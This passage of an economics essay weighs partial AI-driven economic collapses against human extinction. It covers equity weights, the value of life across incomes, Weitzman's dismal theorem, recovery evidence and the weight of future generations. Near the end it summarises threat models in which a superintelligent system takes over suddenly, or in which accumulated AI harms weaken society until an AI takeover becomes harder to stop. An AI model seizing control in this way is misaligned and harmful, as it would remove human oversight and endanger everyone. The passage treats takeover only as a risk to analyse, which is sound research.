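Shimberg describes another objection, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A rule that makes poor people pay for safety at a price based on average incomes may force them to buy protection when they would rather spend the money on food, for example. Sunstein accepts that the objection loses its force when others bear most of the cost. A common value therefore does poor people no such harm if AI developers in rich countries pay for safety measures, but the objection applies again if poor countries have to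 give up growth to make everyone safer, because their own people are then paying.

### What climate deaths add

Bressler's working paper shows how much these choices matter when most of the deaths occur in poor countries. He estimates the *mortality cost of carbon*, the number of deaths caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. His central estimate is one death by 2300 for every 7,309 tonnes, roughly what 5.7 average Americans emit in their lifetimes. Low and lower-middle-income countries account for 83% of these deaths, and Europe for 2%. Niger alone has nearly twice as many deaths as Europe, but if lives are valued in proportion to income, one death in Europe counts as much as 29 in Niger.

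He then calculates the social cost of carbon using the same deaths but valuing them differently. It is $237 a tonne if the value of a life is proportional to national income, and $380 if every life has the world average value. With equity weights and American income as the reference, it is $3,567.

Much of the increase to $3,567 comes from the choice of unit. Shimberg found that using American income as the reference, instead of the world average, raises the weighted figure almost fivefold. The first two figures are a fairer comparison because both are in unweighted dollars. Valuing lives equally raises the total by about 60%.

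Bressler counts only deaths from heat and cold, and heat kills the most people in hot countries, many of which are poor. Deaths from an AI disaster need not follow that pattern. If it disabled hospitals and water systems for months, deaths could be concentrated in poor countries, but a nuclear war could kill a larger share of people in rich ones. Extinction kills the same share everywhere, so the value given to lives in poor countries affects R most when a catastrophe's deaths fall mainly on those countries.

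### One utility function for everyone

Economists could also avoid choosing a separate value for each country's lives. Martin and Pindyck describe the usual approach in research on the value of life, which is to add a constant, b, to the utility function and set the utility of being dead at zero:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η) + b

The constant determines how good it is to be alive at a given level of consumption. An economist can choose it so that v = 6 in the United States, then use the same function for everyone. This is appealing because it is consistent, with one function measuring both the harm from losing income and the harm from dying.

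The comparison breaks down at η = 2. With consumption measured as a multiple of $40,000, the function is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year of life is worth 6 units at $40,000, nothing at one seventh of that (about $5,700), and −3 units at $4,000, so the poorer person's death would count as an improvement. Everyone's death would count as a loss of 6 − 3 = 3 units, half the loss from the richer person's death alone, and each further person on $4,000 would make the calculated loss from extinction smaller.

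Billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year, and most of them go to great lengths to stay alive and to protect their children. The fault is in the function, which gives life at $4,000 a negative value. At η = 2, the difference between living on $40,000 and $4,000 is 9 units, which is more than the entire value of being alive at $40,000.

Lower values of η avoid negative values for the person on $4,000:

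| η | Consumption at which a year of life is worth nothing | Value of a life-year at $4,000, compared with one at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About $100 | 62% |
| 1.4 | About $1,900 | 37% |
| 2 | About $5,700 | Negative |

For the person on $4,000, the value reaches zero when η is about 1.73. Other estimates of v don't solve the problem. At η = 2, raising v to 10, the top of Martin and Pindyck's range, only lowers the level of consumption at which the value is zero to about $3,600. Using the figures in Jones's 2025 paper, American consumption of $56,000 and v of about 4.5, raises that level to about $10,000.

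The evidence on income and the VSL also counts against using this function with a high η. If income rises by 1%, the value of a dollar falls by η% and the utility of being alive rises by 1/v%, so the VSL rises by (η + 1/v)%. In the United States, where v = 6, the income elasticity of the VSL would be about 1.2 at η = 1, 1.6 at η = 1.4 and 2.2 at η = 2. The highest estimate of this elasticity that Shimberg mentions is 1.44. Martin and Pindyck cite a related 2005 result by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, who showed that an elasticity of 0.5 or 0.6 is inconsistent with any η above 1.

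Even at η = 1, where the function works, it assigns a year of the poorer person's life 62% of the value of a year of the richer person's. This gap is in well-being, so equity weights can't remove it as they can a gap in dollars. The delegates who objected in Geneva would probably have objected to this too. Some economists would reply that a year with enough to eat and a warm home contains more well-being than a year without them. But someone could accept that and still think both people lose equally by dying.

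## How much does equity weighting magnify a partial catastrophe?

Imagine a rich country of 1 billion people who each consume $40,000 a year and a poor country of 4 billion who each consume $4,000. An AI disaster kills nobody but cuts consumption by 10% in the rich country and 40% in the poor one. This is the earlier two-person example with populations added. As in Jones's model, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption (v = 6). The losses last for the rest of everyone's lives, so we can compare one year of collapse with one year of everyone being dead. A shorter collapse would be less bad relative to extinction.

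The results are arithmetic on assumed numbers. They show how much the weights matter, not how bad an AI disaster would be.

### Counting dollars

The rich country loses 10% of $40 trillion, or $4 trillion a year. The poor country loses 40% of $16 trillion, or $6.4 trillion. Together they lose $10.4 trillion. Extinction costs six times the world's consumption of $56 trillion, which is $336 trillion. Dividing $10.4 trillion by $336 trillion gives an extinction-equivalent (R) of 3.1%, so it would take about 32 such collapses to do as much harm as one extinction.

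### Adding the weights

With equity weights, the easiest unit to use is one year of the richer person's consumption, valued at what a dollar was worth to that person before the disaster. The richer person loses 6 of these units by dying.

At η = 1, the richer person loses 0.105 units from a 10% loss and the poorer person loses 0.511 from a 40% loss. Multiplying by the populations gives 0.105 billion and 2.04 billion units, or 2.15 billion in total. At η = 2, the richer person loses 0.11 units and the poorer person 6.67, because a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone on $4,000. The total is then 26.8 billion.

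The loss from extinction depends on how the analyst values lives. The table gives R for the three methods from the previous section. Without weights, R was 3.1%.

| How lives are valued | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a multiple of each person's own consumption | 7.2% | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| The same for every life-year | 7.2% | 19% | 89% |
| With one utility function for everyone | 10.3% | 39% | Meaningless |

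**Own consumption.** At η = 1, everyone's life-year counts for 6 units, so the loss from extinction is 30 billion units and R is 2.15/30, or 7.2%. At η = 2, the poorer person's life-year counts for 60 units. The loss from extinction is then 6 billion units in the rich country and 240 billion in the poor one, and R is 26.8/246, or 10.9%. R rises only modestly because the higher η greatly increases the weighted loss from extinction as well as from the collapse.

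**Equal lives.** If every life-year counts for 6 units, nothing changes at η = 1. At η = 2, the loss from extinction is still 30 billion units, while the loss from the collapse is 26.8 billion, so R is 89%. This is the absurd result described earlier, in which a 40% loss is worse for the poorer person than dying. R stays below 100% only because the rich country loses so little. Valuing every life-year at 60 units instead would cut R to 8.9%.

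An analyst could also value lives equally but leave the lost dollars unweighted. If every life-year is worth $240,000, extinction costs $1,200 trillion and R falls to 0.9%. This approach multiplies the value of a poor person's life by ten but gives no extra value to the food and medicine that keep the person alive.

**One utility function.** At η = 1, a year of life is worth 6 units at $40,000 and 3.7 units at $4,000. The loss from extinction is 20.8 billion units, and R is 10.3%. R is higher than under the other two methods because this one makes poor people's deaths count for less, while their lost consumption counts the same. At η = 2, each poor person's life is worth −3 units. The world's lives are then worth 6 billion minus 12 billion, or −6 billion units, so extinction would count as a gain and R has no sensible value.

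At η = 1, weighting makes the collapse roughly two to three times as bad relative to extinction under all three methods. At η = 2, the effect depends almost entirely on how the analyst values poor people's lives. Reporting that weighting raised R is therefore of little use to readers unless the analyst also gives both η and the method.

### Why the poor country's larger share matters

Under the own-consumption method, poverty alone doesn't raise R; the poor country also has to lose a larger share of its consumption. If the same $10.4 trillion loss took 18.6% of everyone's consumption, the richer person would lose about $7,400 and the poorer person about $740. R would be 3.4% at η = 1 and 3.8% at η = 2, barely above the unweighted 3.1%, and that small increase comes from using exact losses.

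The world's R is a weighted average of the two countries' own R values. If each lost dollar has its pre-disaster value, the collapse is 1.7% as bad as death for the richer person and 6.7% as bad for the poorer one. In the unweighted sum, each country's R counts in proportion to its consumption, so the poor country has 29% of the influence and the world's R is 3.1%. At η = 1, each counts in proportion to its population, so the poor country has 80% of the influence and the world's R is 5.7%. At η = 2, the poor country has 98% and the world's R is 6.5%. No choice of η can raise the world's R above the poor country's 6.7%.

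The rest of the increase, to 7.2% and 10.9%, comes from using exact losses. At η = 2, exact losses add more than the weights do, so an economist who applied the usual climate weights to the collapse would miss over half of the increase.

The table shows how R changes with the damage shares, again with lives valued as a multiple of own consumption.

| Loss in rich country / poor country | Unweighted | η = 1 | η = 2 |
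|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 40% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| 10% / 20% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| 18.6% / 18.6% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 40% / 10% | 5.2% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

The second row uses the two-to-one gap that the evidence from natural disasters supports. Weighting then raises R by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, compared with 2.3 to 3.5 in the main case.

### If the rich country loses more

The last row reverses which country is hit harder, as might happen in a banking crisis or a short digital failure. The rich country loses $16 trillion a year and the poor one $1.6 trillion. Without weights, R is 5.2%, making this a much worse disaster than the original one. Weighting cuts R to 3.1% at η = 1 and 2.1% at η = 2, because it gives more influence to the poor country, which was hit less hard.

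Equity weights can change which disaster looks worse. In dollars, the collapse that hits the rich country does about 70% more harm than the one that hits the poor country, but at η = 1 it does less than half as much.

R in the reversed case still depends on the method. With one utility function, it is 4.5% at η = 1, also below the unweighted figure. With equal lives at η = 2, it is 17%, more than three times the unweighted figure. That increase comes from combining η = 2 with equal lives and has little to do with who was hit. A poor person's dollar becomes extremely valuable while the value of the person's life stays fixed, so even a 10% loss looks like a large fraction of a death.

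### When the poor have almost nothing left

A 40% loss would be terrible for someone on $4,000, but most people could probably survive on the remaining $2,400. A worse disaster might leave much less. The next table keeps the rich country's loss at 10% and varies what each person in the poor country has left, with each life valued as a multiple of that person's own consumption.

| Left to each poor person, per year | Unweighted | η = 1 | η = 2 |
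|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| $800 | 5.0% | 22% | 65% |
| $400 | 5.5% | 31% | 146% |
| $40 | 5.9% | 62% | 1,610% |

The unweighted values hardly change after the second row, since a poor country has few dollars left to lose. This is a serious fault, because a fall from $800 to $40 a year takes people from hardship to starvation. With weights, R has no upper limit at either value of η. At η = 2, the collapse counts as worse than extinction once poor people have less than about $560 a year. At η = 1, that happens only when they have about $2 a year, which nobody could live on, so the lack of a limit is mostly a problem for high values of η.

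Climate economists have already encountered this problem. In *How Large is the Uncertainty about Climate Change?*, Tol (2000) ran the FUND climate model many times with randomly chosen inputs. In run 383, water became so scarce in Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union that the region's economy collapsed. The region's losses would have barely affected an unweighted world total in dollars. But Tol multiplied each region's losses by the ratio of world income to regional income, which is the equity weight at η = 1. As the region's income fell towards zero, its weight became enormous and the estimated cost of emissions rose sharply.

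### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Near-total losses can dominate a calculation even when they are very unlikely. Suppose a poor person has a 1% chance of keeping only a tenth of their consumption, a 0.1% chance of keeping a hundredth, a 0.01% chance of keeping a thousandth, and so on. At η = 2, the first possibility adds 0.09 years of consumption to the expected loss, the next adds 0.099, and every later one adds about 0.1, so the sum grows without limit. At η = 1, the same possibilities add up to only about 0.03 years, because the losses grow more slowly than their probabilities shrink.

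Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a more general result, which he called the dismal theorem. He imagined someone who has to use a limited number of past observations to estimate how much future consumption might vary. If the person knew the true spread of outcomes, extreme losses could be so improbable that they hardly mattered. But the spread might be larger than the data suggest, so the person must treat extreme losses as more likely. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a *fat tail*.

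The result depends on how fast the probabilities fall as losses become more extreme. On a logarithmic scale, keeping a hundredth of one's consumption is twice as extreme as keeping a tenth, and keeping a ten-thousandth is twice as extreme as that. With Weitzman's fat tail, each doubling eventually cuts the probability by about the same factor. But at η = 2, the value of a dollar rises a hundredfold at the first doubling, ten-thousandfold at the second and a hundred-millionfold at the third. The value of a dollar therefore eventually rises faster than the probabilities fall, however small they are to begin with.

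Weitzman stated the theorem in terms of how much consumption a person would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. Without some floor under consumption, that amount is infinite for any η above zero, not only for η of 1 or more, and no finite number of observations changes this. Weitzman thought the problem arises wherever nobody knows enough to put a limit on the damage, which describes an AI disaster at least as well as climate change.

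### Putting a floor under the loss

Weitzman's own solution was to count starvation as death, by setting a minimum level of consumption below which a person dies and the loss stops growing. Martin and Pindyck later used his formula for this floor to calculate ε, with s in place of his λ (the value of a life relative to consumption). At η = 2, a λ of 6 gives a floor of one seventh. Weitzman instead compared the whole value of a statistical life with a single year's consumption, which put λ at about 100 and the floor at about 1%.

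With a floor, the answer is finite but depends on where the floor is. Weitzman hoped to know λ only to within a factor of about ten, and thought it should be much higher than 100 if it stood for the value of civilisation. In the final form of his theorem, the value of guaranteed future consumption grows without limit as λ does.

In the invented world, the floor matters most at η = 2. Suppose people in the poor country have $40 a year left, and the analyst counts them as dead. At η = 2, R falls from 1,610% to 98%. At η = 1, it rises from 62% to 80%, which is the share of humanity counted as dead. Both results are more believable than the originals, though the 98% still depends on valuing a poor person's life at ten times a rich person's.

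The floor is also useful when the average loss is less extreme. If people in the poor country lose 40% on average, some will lose nearly everything. Suppose 5% starve and the rest lose 40%. R then rises from 7.2% to 10.8% at η = 1, and from 10.9% to 15.2% at η = 2. Estimating how many people would starve would probably improve R's accuracy more than refining η, because a formula based on average consumption leaves those deaths out.

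### Does the theorem hold in practice?

Nordhaus (2010) replied that Weitzman's result holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2021) describes work by Millner showing that the theorem fails under some other utility functions, or if people can cut emissions. It also cites Horowitz and Lange, who found that changes in saving and investment would prevent the economy from collapsing. Cutting emissions and changing saving and investment both take time. People could save more as the climate warmed over decades, but they would have little chance to do so during a sudden AI failure.

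Anthoff and Tol tested the theorem by running three climate models up to 100,000 times each and measuring how quickly results became rarer as they grew more extreme. This measure, the *tail index*, is below 1 when the average cost is not finite. The DICE and PAGE models gave values well above 2, so the theorem did not apply to them. FUND gave values below 1 when the analyst discounted the future only slightly.

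The models differ in how they represent damage. DICE reduces consumption by a percentage, so even enormous damage leaves some. FUND subtracts an amount of money that can use up a region's whole income. PAGE does too, but it limits how extreme its inputs can be. Anyone modeling AI catastrophes would have to make the same choice, and whether the model produced infinite losses could depend more on that choice than on anything known about AI.

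Equity weights usually made FUND's tail slightly fatter, since poor regions tend to be more vulnerable. With η at 1 and a discount rate of 1% a year on future well-being, one standard estimate of the tail index, which is lower for fatter tails, fell from 1.00 to 0.62. With η at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the weights made the tail thinner, and the index rose from 5.5 to 6.6. Extra carbon dioxide helps crops in the short run, mainly in poorer countries, and a high discount rate gives the short run more influence. As in the reversed case, extra weight on the poor reduces the total harm when the poor do relatively well.

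Another reply is that other countries could send aid. Yohe and Tol, in *Precaution and a Dismal Theorem*, report that enough foreign aid removed the infinite losses from the FUND model when only some regions collapsed. Such aid could be cheap in the invented world. If each person in the poor country has $40 a year left, raising everyone there to $800 costs $3 trillion a year. That is about $3,000 for each person in the rich country, or 8% of the $36,000 they each still have. At η = 1, the aid cuts R from 62% to 22%, including the cost to the donors.

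Yohe and Tol add that aid won't work if the disaster is so widespread that no country can afford to support another. If people in the rich country had only $4,000 a year left, the same aid would take three-quarters of that. Transfers are easier in a disaster that makes some people richer than in a worldwide collapse, which produces no gains to share. In Chen's model of AI-driven growth, the ordinary household's consumption halves without help. If output grows explosively, transferring 30% of the gains raises the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even though more than a quarter of the money is wasted.

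The dismal theorem also proves too much if people take it literally. Yohe and Tol point out that many social problems have a small chance of a terrible outcome. If the expected loss from each were infinite, nobody could decide how to divide money between them. *Risk-Based Care* makes a similar point about intensive care, where the same logic would justify unlimited spending to prevent a death, but hospitals limit their spending. Weitzman (2011) later described himself as far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form. The theorem is still a good reason to report what happens in the worst cases of an AI catastrophe and where the floor is, even though it gives little support for an infinite answer.

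### Using real spending figures

The invented world has a larger poor population and a smaller income gap than the real one. The usual way to group countries is by World Bank income group, but these groups don't measure consumption. The World Bank assigns countries to them by national income per person, converted into dollars at smoothed exchange rates (*Who moves up and why?*, 2026).

World Data Lab's *World Consumer Outlook 2025* (2024) estimates spending for groups of people rather than countries. In 2024, 4.2 billion people spent more than $12 a day, for a total of $57.9 trillion, or 94% of world spending. That is about $13,800 each. The other 4 billion people spent about $3.7 trillion, or a little over $900 each. Average spending in the first group was therefore about fifteen times that in the second.

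The next table applies the own-consumption method to these two halves of humanity. The damage shares are assumptions, as is using v = 6 for everyone.

| Assumed loss, better-off half / poorer half | Unweighted | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 40% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 10.5% |
| 10% / 20% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| 40% / 10% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

In the first row, weighting multiplies R by 2.6 at η = 1 and by 5.3 at η = 2. Both increases are larger than in the invented world, mainly because the unweighted figure is so low. The poorer half accounts for only 6% of spending, so what happens to those 4 billion people barely affects an unweighted sum.

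R is not very sensitive to errors in the spending data. World Data Lab's figures are in nominal dollars, which buy more in poor countries. If each dollar bought twice as much for the poorer half, R in the first row would fall only from 10.5% to 10.0% at η = 2. At η = 1, it wouldn't change, because R then depends only on the number of people in each half and the share they lose. The World Bank reports that Jordan's economy turned out to be nearly 10% larger than earlier figures showed, and a correction like that would make no difference. A new census reduced Togo's estimated population by 11.7%, and a revision like that would matter if it happened across many poor countries.

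The assumed damage shares matter much more. Reducing the poorer half's loss from 40% to 20% cuts R almost in half at η = 1 and by more than half at η = 2.

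## Does the comparison change with recovery and future generations?

The values of R so far assume that the collapse is permanent. But survivors can rebuild, which would end their losses, while the losses from deaths would continue. At a discount rate of 2% a year, ten years of losses add up to about 18% of the same losses continuing forever (1 − 1/1.02¹⁰). If the collapse in the invented world ends after ten years and both countries recover fully, R falls from 7.2% to 1.3% at η = 1, and from 10.9% to 2.0% at η = 2.

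Permanent losses fall partly on people not yet born, so later generations already have some weight in these figures. An analyst could instead count only people alive today and assume they each have forty years left. The loss from a ten-year collapse is then about a third of the loss from one that lasts for the rest of their lives, and R is 2.4% at η = 1 and 3.6% at η = 2.

### How long do countries stay poorer?

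A full recovery within ten years would be unusual. Cerra and Saxena report in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018) that growth usually returns to its old rate after a recession, but output doesn't catch up with its old path. In their earlier sample of 190 countries, output stayed about 5% lower after a balance of payments crisis (when a country runs short of foreign currency), 10% lower after a banking crisis and 15% lower after a twin crisis (both at once). Cerra, Fatás and Saxena report in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* that output in advanced economies also remained far below its earlier trend for over a decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

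The evidence on wars is less consistent. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found that output partially rebounded after civil wars but not significantly after financial crises. Mueller (2012), in a comment on the paper, showed that its coding of civil wars was misleading. After correction, the average civil war reduced output by 18%, more than any other type of crisis in the study.

Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), in a chapter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, estimate a smaller average loss for conflicts since 1946. Output falls by about 3% when fighting starts in a country and by about 7% within five years, and the loss lasts at least a decade. Their average includes many minor conflicts, some with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year. Even so, the losses typically exceed those from financial crises and severe natural disasters. Fighting resumes within five years in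 about 40% of cases, and output then fails to recover.

It is less clear that poorer countries recover more slowly from the same shock. Cerra and Saxena say that poor countries fall behind because their crises are deeper and more frequent, which is different from recovering more slowly from a crisis of the same size. In the working-paper version of *Growth dynamics*, they found that poorer countries catch up during expansions and lose ground through wars and crises. The direct evidence for slower recovery comes mainly from the disaster and pandemic studies described earlier, which rely on models and forecasts.

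All these countries also had a working world economy around them. Balima and colleagues find that neighbours and trading partners lose about 1% of output or less, and only for a few years, so they can keep buying exports and sending aid. West Germany and Japan recovered quickly after 1945 with American help. After a worldwide collapse, perhaps no country could buy exports or send aid on that scale.

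The next table shows how lasting losses affect R in the invented world. It uses a 2% discount rate, with each life valued at a multiple of that person's own consumption. The sizes of the lasting losses are assumptions, chosen to be similar to those Cerra and Saxena found.

| What happens after the disaster | Unweighted | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collapse never ends | 3.1% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
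| Full recovery after ten years | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| After ten years, both countries stay 10% poorer | 1.9% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| After ten years, the rich country stays 5% poorer and the poor country 15% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

At η = 1, staying 10% poorer adds slightly more to R than losing 40% during the ten years of collapse, because it never ends. The last two rows also show that equity weights can reverse a judgment about recovery. If the rich country recovers more fully than the poor one, the world does better in dollars but worse with equity weights.

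### The last one per cent

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of existential risk*, explains that Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, because they would focus on the individual deaths. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. The surviving 1% could rebuild, and humanity might continue for millions of years, whereas extinction would prevent all those later lives.

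A simple formula shows what this does to the comparison. Let R₀ be the extinction-equivalent when only people alive today count. Let F be the value of all the later lives that extinction would prevent, as a multiple of the value of the lives it would cut short. If survivors recover before later generations are born, then:

R = R₀ / (1 + F)

F can be enormous. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of at least 10¹⁶ future lives, which is over a million for each person alive today. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gets 10¹⁷ lives by assuming that 10 billion people are replaced every century for a billion years. The table applies the formula to the ten-year collapse.

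| Value of future lives (F) | Unweighted | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 1.25 million (Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives) | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 35 million |

In every row, η = 2 gives an R about 3.5 times the unweighted one. That matters when F is small but makes no practical difference when F is a million, because the collapse is then trivial compared with extinction either way.

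The table holds F fixed across the columns, which is a simplification. If future people are richer, F would be smaller at η = 2, because at that value the own-consumption method gives richer people's lives less weight.

R would also stop shrinking if consumption stayed 10% lower for every later generation. At η = 1, each generation would lose about 1.8% of the value of their lives, so R could never fall below 1.8%, however large F became. But evidence covering a few decades can't show that a loss would last a million years.

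*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) takes the argument to its limit by adding up destruction over the time it lasts, so that permanent harm is infinite. R would then be zero for any disaster that people recover from, and no finite benefit could justify even a tiny chance of extinction. Like a literal reading of Weitzman's dismal theorem, this would justify unlimited spending. By the same measure, a permanent 1% fall in consumption would also be infinitely bad. A finite F avoids both problems.

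### Is it a loss never to be born?

Many people would set F at zero because they think that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that people who are never conceived don't exist to miss anything. For example, few would say that a couple who stop at two children have harmed the third child they didn't have. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* raises this objection by asking of the loss of future lives, "a cost to whom?" On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills 8 billion people, and R for the ten-year collapse stays at 2.4% to 3.6%.

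The usual challenge is that if misery counts against creating someone, it's hard to see why happiness should count for nothing. Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child certain to live in agony, and the obvious reason is how bad that life would be. Defenders reply that a miserable child would have a complaint against the parents, while a happy child who was never conceived has none. This answer is coherent, but it requires treating good and bad lives differently.

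The view can also rank lasting damage as worse than extinction. Suppose the welfare of later generations counts if they exist, but their absence is no loss. A disaster that left everyone 10% poorer forever would then harm every later generation, while extinction would harm only people alive today. At η = 1, with a constant population and no discounting, the 10% loss alone would outweigh everyone's death after about 2,300 years. Most people would still choose the 10% loss over extinction. Someone could avoid this ranking by saying that the disaster doesn't harm later generations, since different people would have been born without it, but this would also imply that leaving our descendants a ruined planet does them no harm.

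A different approach judges the world by people's average well-being. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) calculates the most well-being that the present generation should give up to prevent extinction under this approach. The amount equals the number of future people multiplied by how far their average well-being exceeds everyone else's. A large future population can therefore still make extinction enormously worse than a partial collapse, but only if future lives are better than average. If they would be worse, extinction would raise the average, and the approach wouldn't justify any sacrifice to prevent it.

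### Spending without settling the value of the future

Governments can justify large spending on preventing catastrophes without choosing a value for F. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for such spending doesn't depend on future generations.

One calculation starts from Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Combining these gives at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more. An American alive today would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

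Shulman and Thornley then propose measures such as AI safety research, better protective equipment and taking nuclear missiles off high alert, which together would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. If these reduced the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, near the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the benefit at 7% a year for ten years. The benefit still comes to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

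The weakest part of the estimate is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it only by saying that the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. They also treat Ord's 10% estimate for AI as the chance of at least 5 billion deaths, though his definition of existential catastrophe includes some that people survive. But they think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. They also leave out the benefits to everyone who isn't American.

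The risk of smaller disasters can justify spending in the same way. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a similar pandemic would cost as much, reducing its yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures they propose to cost.

Shulman and Thornley also think that an argument based on future lives would justify more than a democracy would accept. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from British limits on radiation risk, counts future lives, and puts the acceptable yearly chance of destroying the Earth far below 1 in 10²². A government that took such figures seriously would have to ask its citizens for extreme sacrifices, and Shulman and Thornley expect that it would lose public support.

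F still affects which measures are worth funding. A sealed refuge where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild would do almost nothing for anyone else alive today. It would replace extinction with a catastrophe that leaves survivors, like the war in Parfit's example, and that change is worth a great deal if F is large and very little if F is zero. Shulman and Thornley think governments should pay for refuges only to the extent that present citizens want them.

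### What the public thinks

Most people do not share Parfit's view, at least at first. Schubert and colleagues asked British and American participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Among those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

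In the British sample, the share rose to 47% when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and to 50% when the researchers reminded participants about the long-term consequences. It reached 77% (67% in the United States) when participants were told that survivors would eventually build a far better world. Many people therefore seem to care about the long-term future but don't think of it when they picture billions of deaths. However, a better future also makes extinction a greater loss, so some participants may have reacted to the new facts without changing their values.

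Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, they put reducing extinction risk sixth and reducing poverty second.

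Survey answers suggest that a government using a very large F would be imposing a value that few of its citizens hold without prompting, but the answers can't settle whether preventing a happy life is a loss.

### Could a partial collapse lead to extinction?

A partial collapse could make extinction more likely later, although the comparison so far has treated them as separate events. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an *accumulative* one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms from AI weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

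Her illustration is set in 2040. Disinformation and surveillance have destroyed trust, and automation has left many people without work. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with problems at home to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since most of the world recovered from the pandemic's disruption.

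*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) describes in more detail how one harm could make others worse. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated emergencies could use up the money and staff needed for the next one, and disinformation could stop people agreeing on what has gone wrong. Wealthy people might be too well protected to see the need to act. Bales thinks a society in this state would find it harder to stop an AI takeover, and adds in a footnote that it could also be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. He claims only that this path is plausible enough to study.

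Let ΔP be the amount by which a collapse raises the chance of later extinction. Then:

total loss = direct loss + ΔP × extinction loss

Dividing by the extinction loss gives:

total R = direct R + ΔP

Suppose the ten-year collapse with full recovery raises the later chance of extinction by 3 percentage points. At η = 2, total R is 2.0% + 3%, or 5.0%, so the added risk matters more than the collapse itself. Total R is 4.3% at η = 1 and 3.6% without weights. Equity weights at η = 2 therefore multiply the direct loss by 3.5 but the total by only 1.4. They don't change the added 3% because they affect the loss from extinction equally in the numerator and denominator of R.

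Delay makes the added term smaller. At a 2% discount rate, extinction twenty years after the collapse would count about two thirds as much as immediate extinction, so the 3 points would become 2. Giving more weight to future generations has the opposite effect. If F is 10, the direct loss at η = 2 is 0.3%, and a ΔP of half a percentage point would exceed it. For someone who accepts Bostrom's figures, nearly all the harm from a partial collapse comes from ΔP.

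Nobody has measured ΔP, but the superforecasters' 2022 medians for 2100 give a loose upper limit. By those medians, about 18% of catastrophes would lead to extinction even if every extinction began with a smaller catastrophe. The experts' medians give a limit of 25%. Those limits are for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, and the figure for a collapse without mass deaths could be close to zero.

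ΔP could even be negative. Bales notes that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation of AI, and a collapse that closed chip factories would also delay more dangerous systems. Someone who gave future generations enormous weight might then have to welcome a disaster that ruined billions of lives if it slightly reduced the chance of extinction. Most people would see that as a reason not to judge disasters by ΔP alone.

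ΔP may also depend on which countries suffer, for reasons unrelated to the value of a dollar. A collapse in a country with nuclear weapons or leading AI laboratories could endanger everyone, even if its people were rich and lost a small share of their consumption. In the invented world, equity weights made the collapse in the poor country count as worse. If the rich country controlled the dangerous technology, ΔP could reverse that ranking.

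Permanent decline is different because people survive it, and equity weights apply to their losses. If a temporary collapse had a one in ten chance of becoming permanent, R would be about 0.6 percentage points higher at η = 1 and 0.9 points higher at η = 2 than with a full recovery after ten years. Without weights, it would be only about 0.25 points higher.

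## How do these losses change the AI risk worth taking for growth?

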